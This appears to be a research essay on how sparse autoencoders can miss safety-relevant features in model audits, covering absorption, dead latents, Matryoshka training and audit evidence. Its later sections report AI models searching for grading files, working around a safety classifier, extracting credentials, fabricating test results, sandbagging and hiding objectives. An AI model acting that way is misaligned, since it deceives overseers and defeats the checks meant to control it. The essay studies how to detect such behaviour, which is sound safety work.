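*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains this with the word "short". An ideal SAE would have one latent for words that start with S and another for "short", and both would fire on that word. If their directions were perpendicular with length 1 and each latent had a value of 1, the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would give an equally good reconstruction with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, using the single latent would also free a slot for another latent.

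They found this in one of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

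To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers prompted it for the word's first letter. Switching off latent 1085 affected the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off made little difference.

To measure how often this happens, they then trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters and looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's own latents missed. They counted a miss as absorption if one other latent, with a direction slightly similar to the probe's, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature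 or the general latent fires weakly.

A wider dictionary may have a latent for a rarer concept, in line with the frequency rule, but its latents for general concepts may miss more examples of those concepts, so it is not necessarily safer. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments on a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

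The usual checks can easily miss such a hole. Templeton and colleagues found it easier to measure whether a latent's description fits the text on which it fires than whether the latent fires on all the text that fits its description. Latent 6510 would do well on the easier test.

If the same thing happened to a latent labelled "deception", it might fire on lies in novels and in emails, but not when a model deliberately fails a test, because a more specific latent fires there. An auditor who monitors only the "deception" latent would miss those cases. The information is still in the dictionary, unlike in hedging, so an auditor might find it by looking at all the active latents. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a reason for concern but don't test it. First letters are unusually prone to absorption, because every word has exactly one and many words have their own latents. Absorption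 rates may be lower for a concept that depends on a whole conversation.

### Matryoshka SAEs as a compromise

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Its loss adds up five reconstruction errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

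Here x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and so on up to x̂₅, which uses all of them. (The full loss also has a small term that keeps latents alive.) If the general latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later, the general latent has to fire on "Lily" as well, or the smaller reconstructions would lose the information that "Lily" is female.

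With 40 latents active on average, the results compare with those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

An auditor who chose between the two by explained variance would pick the one with ten times as much absorption. Switching off the Matryoshka SAE's latents for one concept also did less damage to other concepts. Its scores mostly improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell.

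Training took about 50% longer, but this may still save compute for someone who would otherwise train several widths. Separate SAEs at all five sizes would have 118,784 latents in total, 1.8 times as many as the largest alone, and would take roughly 1.8 times as much compute to train.

The weakness is hedging, because the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct activations by themselves. They therefore behave like a very narrow SAE, in the range of widths where Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found hedging to be worst. The three researchers point out that hedging adds part of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts part of it. They therefore multiply the error for each smaller set of latents by a weight below 1, so that the two effects partly cancel.

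In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested sizes and made each weight 0.75 times the next larger size's, so the smallest set had a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, on probing and on one of two tests of isolating concepts. Higher weights did better on the other test, which the researchers can't fully explain. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance both failures for every feature.

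Matryoshka training is now widely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Google used it for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

The tests also used common concepts, such as first letters, professions and languages. A latent for a rare concept would probably be in the outermost set, where it helps with only one of the five reconstructions. It is an open question whether the method makes such latents more or less likely to form.

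### When too few latents can be active

A dictionary with enough latents can still hedge if it can use too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five features, with two active on average. An SAE with five latents learned the features perfectly when it could use two at a time. When another SAE started from this correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average, training turned its latents into mixtures of correlated features.

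A larger version had 50 features, with 11 active on average. With only five active latents allowed, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Allowing too few active latents affected every latent, but with too many (18), the SAE still learned many features correctly.

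Features that rarely occur together are a particular problem, because most pairs of topics fit that description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. A "deception" latent could pick up many small components like this, which would make it noisier for detection and less precise for steering.

To find a good number of active latents for real models, they measured how strongly a dictionary's directions overlap with arbitrary activations. If each direction represents one feature, most should overlap very little, because most features are absent from any given token. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap became much worse below about 200 active latents. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks also peaked at around 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Even the least sparse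 of the three Gemma Scope 2 versions has a target of only 60 to 150, although the best number for Gemma 3 may be different.

The best number of active latents also depends on the task. In the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, individual latents did best with about 25 to 50 active in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Even within a single SAE, one number may not suit every latent. At 750 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, some directions seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

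Choosing the right number may not be enough either. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive the best possible solution for a simplified SAE. That solution recovers the true features only when each one is extremely rare. Otherwise some features come out too weak and others vanish. The problem can be reduced by giving less weight to the parts of the activation where features overlap most.

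These results affect how to interpret comparisons between dictionaries that take less compute to train and those that take more. Ghilardi and colleagues kept 128 latents active in their Pythia SAEs, and Lawson and colleagues kept 32 active in most of their multi-layer SAEs. Nobody has reported the right number of active latents for those models. If it is higher than the number used, a dictionary with a lower FVU may have better latents, or it may just mix correlated features more effectively.

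## Do dead latents make a dictionary smaller than it looks?

Dead latents make a dictionary smaller than its stated width, because a latent that never fires represents nothing. For some models, most of the dictionary's latents are dead before training starts, but dictionaries for language models can usually avoid the problem easily.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. When a latent doesn't fire on a token, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a slight change to its encoder weights wouldn't make it fire, so the gradients of its weights are zero. If the latent doesn't fire on any token, its weights never change, and it can start firing again only if other parts of the SAE change.

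Dead latents still take compute to train. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a dictionary with 34 million latents. Only about 12 million were alive, so roughly two-thirds of the training compute went to latents that were dead by the end. The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. That left about 15 million alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as wide. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when no steps were taken to prevent it.

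By the frequency rule, if half of a dictionary's latents are dead, the rarest concept it reaches should be twice as common as it would be with all of them live. Even the number of live latents can overstate the dictionary's useful size, because it includes any latent that fires on every token and so doesn't help tell tokens apart. Shi and colleagues add that a low share of dead latents shows only that the SAE is using its dictionary, not that the live latents match the model's features.

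### How the average activation silences latents

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the average activation at a layer. Before training, a latent's encoder weights e point in a random direction and the SAE's offsets are zero, so the latent's score on an activation x is e·x. If μ is the average activation, the score has two parts:

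e·x = e·μ + e·(x − μ)

A latent's input has one part that is the same for every token and another that depends on the token. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets about +10 from it on every token, and one with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The varying part is usually between −2 and 2, so the first latent always fires and the second never does.

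Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. They predict that the share of latents with a score below zero on every token is

Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. C is roughly the highest value the varying part reaches, measured in standard deviations above zero, and is 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. A latent stays inactive if its constant part is so far below zero that adding this highest value still doesn't bring the total above zero. The constant parts of different latents are spread in proportion to ‖μ‖ and the varying parts in proportion to ‖σ‖, so these two quantities affect the result only through their ratio.

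In a TopK SAE, a latent can also score above zero and still never be among the k highest. When γ is large, the constant parts largely decide the ranking, so nearly the same latents come top on every token. The share that never reaches the top k, including latents that never rise above zero, is approximately

Φ(t − C/γ)

where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/n, and n is the number of latents. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, t is 2.42. The two formulas give these shares at the start of training:

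| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | formula unreliable |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

A wider dictionary doesn't help much. With γ at 3 and 64 latents still active, increasing the dictionary from 8,192 to 65,536 latents raises the number alive at the start from about 1,300 to only about 3,100.

### From proteins to language models

To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues measured γ and the share of dead latents at random initialization for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 when their orderings match exactly, was 0.82 for latents that never rose above zero and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. The first formula predicted 5% to 15% too many deaths at some layers of protein models, where the varying part sometimes reached eight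 standard deviations instead of about four.

SAEs trained with identical settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The share also varied by layer within ESM3, a protein model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

To test whether the average activation causes dead latents or only correlates with them, Simon and colleagues removed it. The share of latents that were dead at the start of training fell from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost nothing on ESM3. The trained ESM3 dictionaries also matched more of 187 known biological concepts. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents had a good match for 73 of them, while one with 2,048 latents, trained with the average removed, had a good match for 100.

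Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model in the main comparison (GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large). All three are far smaller than the models that auditors usually examine. Even in these models, many latents can start out dead. At one late layer of GPT-2, 33% of latents were never among the 64 most active before training, and subtracting the average activation brought this to zero.

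SAEs for larger language models can still have many dead latents, particularly if they read attention outputs instead of the residual stream. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that these outputs effectively use only about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Many latents that start in random directions therefore point largely towards parts of the space the model hardly uses. In SAEs with a million latents for Llama-3.1 8B's attention outputs, 87% of the latents were dead. Starting the latents in directions the outputs do use, and changing the optimiser, brought this below 1%.

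The average activation can't fully explain Anthropic's 2024 result either. All three of its dictionaries were trained on the same layer, so γ was the same for each, and the formula for latents that never rise above zero doesn't depend on width. Yet the share of dead latents was far higher in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest. Much of the increase probably arose during training.

### What each remedy fixes

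Mean-centring removes the constant part of the score by subtracting the average activation before the encoder. Researchers do this by setting the SAE's offset c to the average at the start of training, which adds no computation when the SAE runs. Otherwise, the SAE has to learn the offset during training, which can be slow. On artificial data with γ at about 20, the offset had moved only 90% of the way to the average after 2 million steps. When Simon and colleagues held the offset at zero, the latents that had started below zero on every token never recovered.

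The number of dead latents can depend on which average is subtracted from the activations. A few tokens with very large activations can pull the ordinary mean far from a typical token's activation. At one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead with no average subtracted, and 89% were dead after subtracting the ordinary mean. None were dead after subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

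Gao and colleagues introduced an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by live ones, which adds about 10% to the compute. It mainly helps latents that score above zero but rank too low to be selected, because latents that score below zero still get no gradient. At a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25% with the auxiliary loss and almost none with mean-centring.

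Where the average is less of a problem, the auxiliary loss may be enough. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini's numerical representations of medical texts. With 64 latents active, the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 on average, although the result varied a lot between three random seeds. Even without the auxiliary loss, allowing 256 active latents reduced the number of dead latents to 374.

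Resampling gives dead latents new weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a version that picks a random example for each dead latent, computes the SAE's error on it and points the latent in the direction of that error. This works however far below zero the latent's old score was, but a large average activation could silence the latent again. Random examples also seldom include rare concepts. With 1,000 dead latents to reset, the chance of picking even one token with a one-in-a-million feature is about 0.1%.

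None of these methods prevents all dead latents. Too high a learning rate or too strong a sparsity penalty can make latents stop activating during training. In one mean-centred SAE for an image generator, the strongest penalty left about 80% dead. On Evo1, a DNA model in which four directions hold 99% of the variance, mean-centring still left 73% of latents dead at the start of training. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance fixed this, but it changes what the SAE is trained to reconstruct.

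*Aligned Training* (2026), a newer method, tries to prevent dead latents by restricting how the SAE's weights can change during training. The paper reports almost none on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Ordinary ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents had roughly 20% dead.

### Could sharing or copying make it worse?

A shared dictionary could have more dead latents, because one offset can't centre several layers with different averages. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the formulas give an idea of the possible effect. Suppose two layers have equally variable activations, their averages differ by 6‖σ‖, and a shared SAE uses an offset halfway between those averages. Each layer is then off-centre by 3‖σ‖, in opposite directions, so γ is effectively 3 at both.

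Before training, 8% of latents would never rise above zero at the first layer, and a different 8% never would at the second. None would count as dead overall, because the offset that lowers a latent at one layer raises it at the other. In a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents, 16% could reach the top 64 at the first layer and a different 16% at the second, so the remaining 68% would be dead at both.

Neighbouring layers may have much closer averages than this. Ghilardi and colleagues group layers by the angle between their activations, which should favour layers whose averages point the same way. But angles ignore length, and Lawson and colleagues found that activations are longer in later layers. Sharing could also keep some latents alive, because each latent can fire at several layers.

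The closest evidence comes from Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAEs, which use one offset for every layer. On the smallest Pythia model, SAEs with more dead latents had a higher error at the last layer. They attribute this to the larger scale of that layer's activations, which affects the auxiliary loss, so the result doesn't establish whether different averages cause latents to die. They also count a latent as alive if it fires at any layer. An auditor using a shared dictionary should count live latents separately for each layer, since a latent that fires only at layer 3 doesn't help at layer 6.

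Subtracting each layer's own average before the shared encoder would avoid the problem and would require storing only one extra vector per layer.

A copied SAE has a similar weakness because its initial offset suits the source layer or model. If the destination has a different average, every latent's score shifts by a constant amount. The copied latents are no longer random, so the formulas don't predict how many would stop firing. Further training could correct the offset, but it might take too long. In the artificial data, the offset took about 200,000 steps to get within 1% of the average, even when γ was 5 or less. At the same batch size, fine-tuning a copy on 100 million tokens takes only about 24,000 steps.

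Replacing the offset with the destination's geometric median before fine-tuning would be easy to try. The dead latents in a copied dictionary might even be useful, because they could learn the destination's new features without replacing old ones. They would need an auxiliary loss or resampling to start learning.

### Dead, or just rare?

A latent that never fires in a test may be dead, or the test may not have included the concept it represents. Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire on 100,000 examples. A working latent that fires at random on one token in a million would have a 90% chance of being counted as dead. This error probably matters little for their results, since the number of dead latents hardly changed when they used more examples.

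The difference between dead and rare latents matters more for very wide dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues tested for dead latents on 10 million tokens, but a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample that size. Some of the roughly 22 million latents they counted as dead may therefore have been rare. Artificial data avoids this ambiguity. In the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, even the rarest features appear about once in 2,000 samples, so if a latent never fires in a long test, the rarity of a feature can't be the reason.

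Mistaking rare latents for dead ones could remove the latents an auditor most wants. Someone might delete every latent counted as dead to save memory, or resampling might overwrite a rare latent that was working. The auxiliary loss could also pull a rare latent away from its concept by training it to reconstruct unrelated errors, though this is an inference. Simon and colleagues' version treats a latent as dead after 256,000 examples without firing, and a one-in-a-million latent would have a 77% chance of going that long without firing. A longer waiting period, such as the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use, makes the problem much less likely for a latent of that frequency.

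A rare latent can also become dead. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, and these go out of date while a latent isn't firing. When the latent next fires, it can get an update so large that it never fires again. The optimiser that Wang and colleagues used avoids this by updating the averages only when there is a gradient. Larger batches should help too. A latent that fires on one token in a million will fire about once every 244 steps with 4,096 tokens per step, but about once every eight steps with the 131,072 that Gao and colleagues use.

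Testing on more text can separate rare latents from dead ones. A latent that fires at random on one token in N has a 95% chance of firing at least once in 3N tokens, so finding a latent that fires once in a million tokens takes about 3 million tokens, and finding one that fires once in 100 million takes about 300 million. Firings usually come in bursts, which raises the amount of text needed, but text about the dangers an auditor is checking for could reveal the relevant latents much sooner.

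## Have missing features affected real safety audits?

No documented safety audit seems to have failed because its dictionary was shared, transferred or too narrow. This is only slightly reassuring, because developers publish few details of their dictionaries, and an audit that missed a feature would look the same as one with nothing to find. Better evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Tools that expose a model's internals have helped in some of these tests, but in one with 56 models, an automated auditor did best with tools that only let it prompt the model and read the answers.

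### What developers disclose

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it tried SAE latents in its alignment assessment, which looks for deception and other unwanted behaviour. It also tried attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

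The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes in more detail how Anthropic used an SAE. Anthropic trained it on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The description doesn't include the SAE's width, its number of active latents or its training text, so outsiders can't estimate how rare a concept can be before the dictionary is likely to miss it.

Anthropic trained this SAE on one snapshot of the model, saved during post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant). But Anthropic analyzed several early versions of the model, so it may have used the SAE on versions other than the one it was trained on. Closely related versions probably share most of their features, but a feature that formed after the snapshot would have no latent in the SAE. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not fully apply to the final model.

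Anthropic used the SAE to monitor the model during post-training:

1. Build pairs of contrasting texts, and use them to find latents for a list of concepts. The list included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
2. Sample transcripts from training at intervals, and record each latent's highest value in each transcript.
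3. Flag a transcript if this value would be in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts, and remove groups in which the latent fired for an uninteresting reason, such as a story about the concept.
5. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour, and have people review the worst cases.

About 1% of ordinary transcripts will pass the threshold for any one latent. If Anthropic monitored, for example, 50 latents that fired independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would pass at least one threshold, so the later steps matter. But those steps can't recover a transcript that no latent flagged.

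In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored. The model eventually found files that specified the grading criteria.

Anthropic also used the SAE to study sessions in which the model had acted too aggressively. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired while the model wrote the plan, although it mentioned none of these in the text.

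A second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor with only the latents might have taken them as evidence that the model believed it was doing something wrong.

Anthropic published only a few examples of each kind. These examples show that the dictionary had useful latents for some safety-relevant concepts, but they can't show how often the model did something similar without any monitored latent firing.

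### From latents to written descriptions

Anthropic used the same monitoring method for Claude Opus 4.7, but its more recent cards describe a different tool. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released in September, has a section on the model's internals that describes work with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and doesn't mention SAEs.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer reads an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two parts together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. An NLA therefore resembles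 an SAE, with text in place of the list of latents.

The verbalizer doesn't need a separate latent for every concept. It starts with the model's own vocabulary, so it may be able to name concepts that an SAE of any practical width would miss. But like an SAE, it is trained on average reconstruction error, and mentioning a rare feature does little to lower that average. The verbalizer can also invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported if it comes up consistently, especially at several tokens, and a feature that is active on only one token might not meet that standard.

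For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used an NLA to look for differences between what the model said and what its activations represented. In one long simulated conversation, the model gave emotional support to a user who had become dependent on it. The conversation never mentioned grading, but the NLA repeatedly described the conversation as an exercise that someone would score. In another case, the model told a user that its new strategy for a computer game had won in test runs. The model had not run any tests, and the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model was making them up.

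Real models have features similar to the "this conversation is a test" feature used as an example in earlier sections, and such features may be common in audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score how far internal readouts showed the model treating an audit as a test and letting that shape its behaviour. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

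The NLA analysis of Mythos 5.1 covered only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early snapshot. A hidden goal that produced no suspicious behaviour would not have been in the sample. SAEs may still have an advantage for wider searches, because checking one latent on one token takes little more than a dot product of the activation and the latent's encoder weights, while an NLA has to generate text with a copy of the model.

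It's less clear what part SAEs play in audits at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September, OpenAI revised the alignment discussion in its card for GPT-6 Astra. The revisions concern behavioural tests, such as a honeypot (a tempting opportunity to misbehave), and the model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, neither of which requires an SAE.

Google DeepMind (2025) presents its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs as tools for studying jailbreaks and mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. The SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 began as copies of those for the base versions, so transferred dictionaries are already in use for safety research. However, these SAEs are for the open Gemma models, so they don't show how the company audits Gemini, its main commercial model.

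### Tests with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. The researchers first taught the model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. It also exploited others that this training had not covered.

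Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. Because these teams had several advantages, the game doesn't show whether SAEs were necessary. The training data also contained direct clues to the objective. If a model acquired a goal by accident, there might be no such clues, and tools like SAEs would then matter more.

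*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set the harder task of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another team couldn't reliably tell them from models that were really weaker. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the weaker models too, so improvement after training wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging.

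*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours, some of which are subtle and others obvious. The researchers used an AI agent instead of human teams to investigate each model with different sets of tools, and compared how often it succeeded with each set.

White-box tools, which use a model's internals, sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these had other language models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that did well on their own didn't always help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

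An audit still fails if a fuller dictionary contains the right latent but the agent doesn't look at it or doesn't understand it. Restoring the latents that cheaper dictionaries lose might then make little difference to how many audits succeed. It's also possible that the agent learned little from white-box tools because the latents it needed were missing. *AuditBench* compares types of tools, so its overall results can't distinguish between these explanations.

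The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training models better not to confess made audits even harder. A method that does well on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore do much worse on behaviour that arose naturally.

NLAs, which appeared three months after *AuditBench*, did better on another automated benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and those with NLAs outperformed the baselines and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data. *AuditBench* therefore shows only that its agent got more from other tools, not that internals are a poor source of evidence in general.

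### SAEs and linear probes

If an auditor already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two under conditions that they expected to favour SAEs:

- few labelled examples
- many more examples of one class than the other
- some incorrect labels
- test data that differed from the training data

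An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. But they might make a concept easier to find when labels are few or unreliable, because a probe could use a few meaningful latents instead of thousands of raw activation values.

SAE-based probes performed best on some of the datasets, but adding them to a toolbox of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also looked promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor labels in datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

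In a Google DeepMind experiment, a probe detected harmful intent better from the original activations than from the SAE's reconstruction, which also suggests that the SAE missed relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

Supporters of SAEs reply that these experiments test the wrong use. The position paper on discovering unknown concepts accepts that SAEs can be a poor way to detect a concept one can already name, but argues that they are good at suggesting concepts nobody thought to test.

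The Mythos Preview card has an example of this use. When the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code, it searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Anthropic found latents for security risks, one for persisting after failure and one for fallback methods. It also found a latent that normally fires on phrases like "jackpot" and that grew stronger as the model made progress. An auditor probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe for that one.

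In this example, the analysts already knew the transcript was worrying, so the latents helped them explain the behaviour rather than discover it. The latents also represent fairly common ideas, which even a modest dictionary might include. Successes like this one are therefore weak evidence about whether a dictionary would contain a rare feature.

Most of the monitoring during post-training started from concepts that Anthropic had listed in advance, though it also added latents that its staff had noticed while reading individual transcripts. Anthropic could also have trained linear probes on the contrasting pairs of texts it used to find latents for the listed concepts, but the description of the monitoring includes no comparison between the two methods. One practical advantage of a latent is that reviewers can look at other text on which it fires and see whether it responds to something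 irrelevant.

An auditor could use SAEs to form a hypothesis and then test it with a probe. But if a concept has no recognisable latent, the auditor would miss it and wouldn't know to train a probe for it.

NLAs are now an alternative to SAEs for exploration too, because an investigator can read their descriptions without choosing a concept first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability for safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They consider it unclear whether current methods are enough for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

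### What a clean result is worth

Developers draw conclusions from what their audits fail to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. One of the four supporting claims is based on its alignment assessment, and the others are based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, and how Anthropic trained these models. The assessment also includes behavioural tests, so the argument doesn't depend on a single dictionary.

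Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a dangerous feature, and d the chance that the audit would reveal it if it did. Suppose also that a model without the feature always gets a clean result. After a clean result, the probability that the feature exists is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

With π at 10% and d at 60%, this is 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. If d is only 10%, it is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9.1%, which is barely below the original 10%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured π or d for a real audit.

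| Chance that the audit reveals the feature | Probability of the feature after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 91% | 1.0% |

The value of d depends on the text and the auditor as well as the dictionary. The feature has to be active in the text the auditor uses, the dictionary needs a latent for it, and the auditor has to recognise what the latent means. Suppose the dictionary has an 80% chance of containing a suitable latent and the auditor has a 75% chance of noticing and understanding it, so d is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. If a cheaper dictionary halves the chance of a suitable latent, d falls to 30%, and a clean result leaves the probability at 7.2% instead of 4.3%. A perfect dictionary would lower it only to 2.7%, because the auditor would still have a 25% chance of missing or misunderstanding the latent.

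A clean result is slightly weaker evidence of safety if some harmless models trigger alarms that reviewers can't dismiss. If 20% of them do, and the other inputs stay the same, the probability that a model is harmful after a clean result is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 5.3%.

Several methods can together give much stronger evidence than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose behavioural tests also have a 60% chance of revealing the problem. If they fail independently of the SAE, both will miss it only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. Clean results from both would then lower the probability of a problem from 10% to about 1.7%. If both always miss the same problems, the probability stays at 4.3%. Two dictionaries trained on the same text are probably closer to the second case for rare concepts, because the concepts are equally rare for both.

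Planted behaviours are the most direct way to estimate d, but the estimates would be rough. Suppose an auditor found the behaviour in 34 of 56 models, or 61%. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 13 percentage points. With a 10% prior, a clean result on a new model would leave a probability of between about 3% and 5.5% that the model has the behaviour. This range assumes that the new model's problem is about as hard to find as the planted ones. The differences between training methods in *AuditBench* give reason to doubt that.

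In a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI makes the related point that observing no failures in its behavioural tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It asks readers to consider the results together with the failures that remain, the evidence that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

### Why a failure would be hard to notice

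An Anthropic search unrelated to SAEs missed an incident that staff found later during other work. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

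Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

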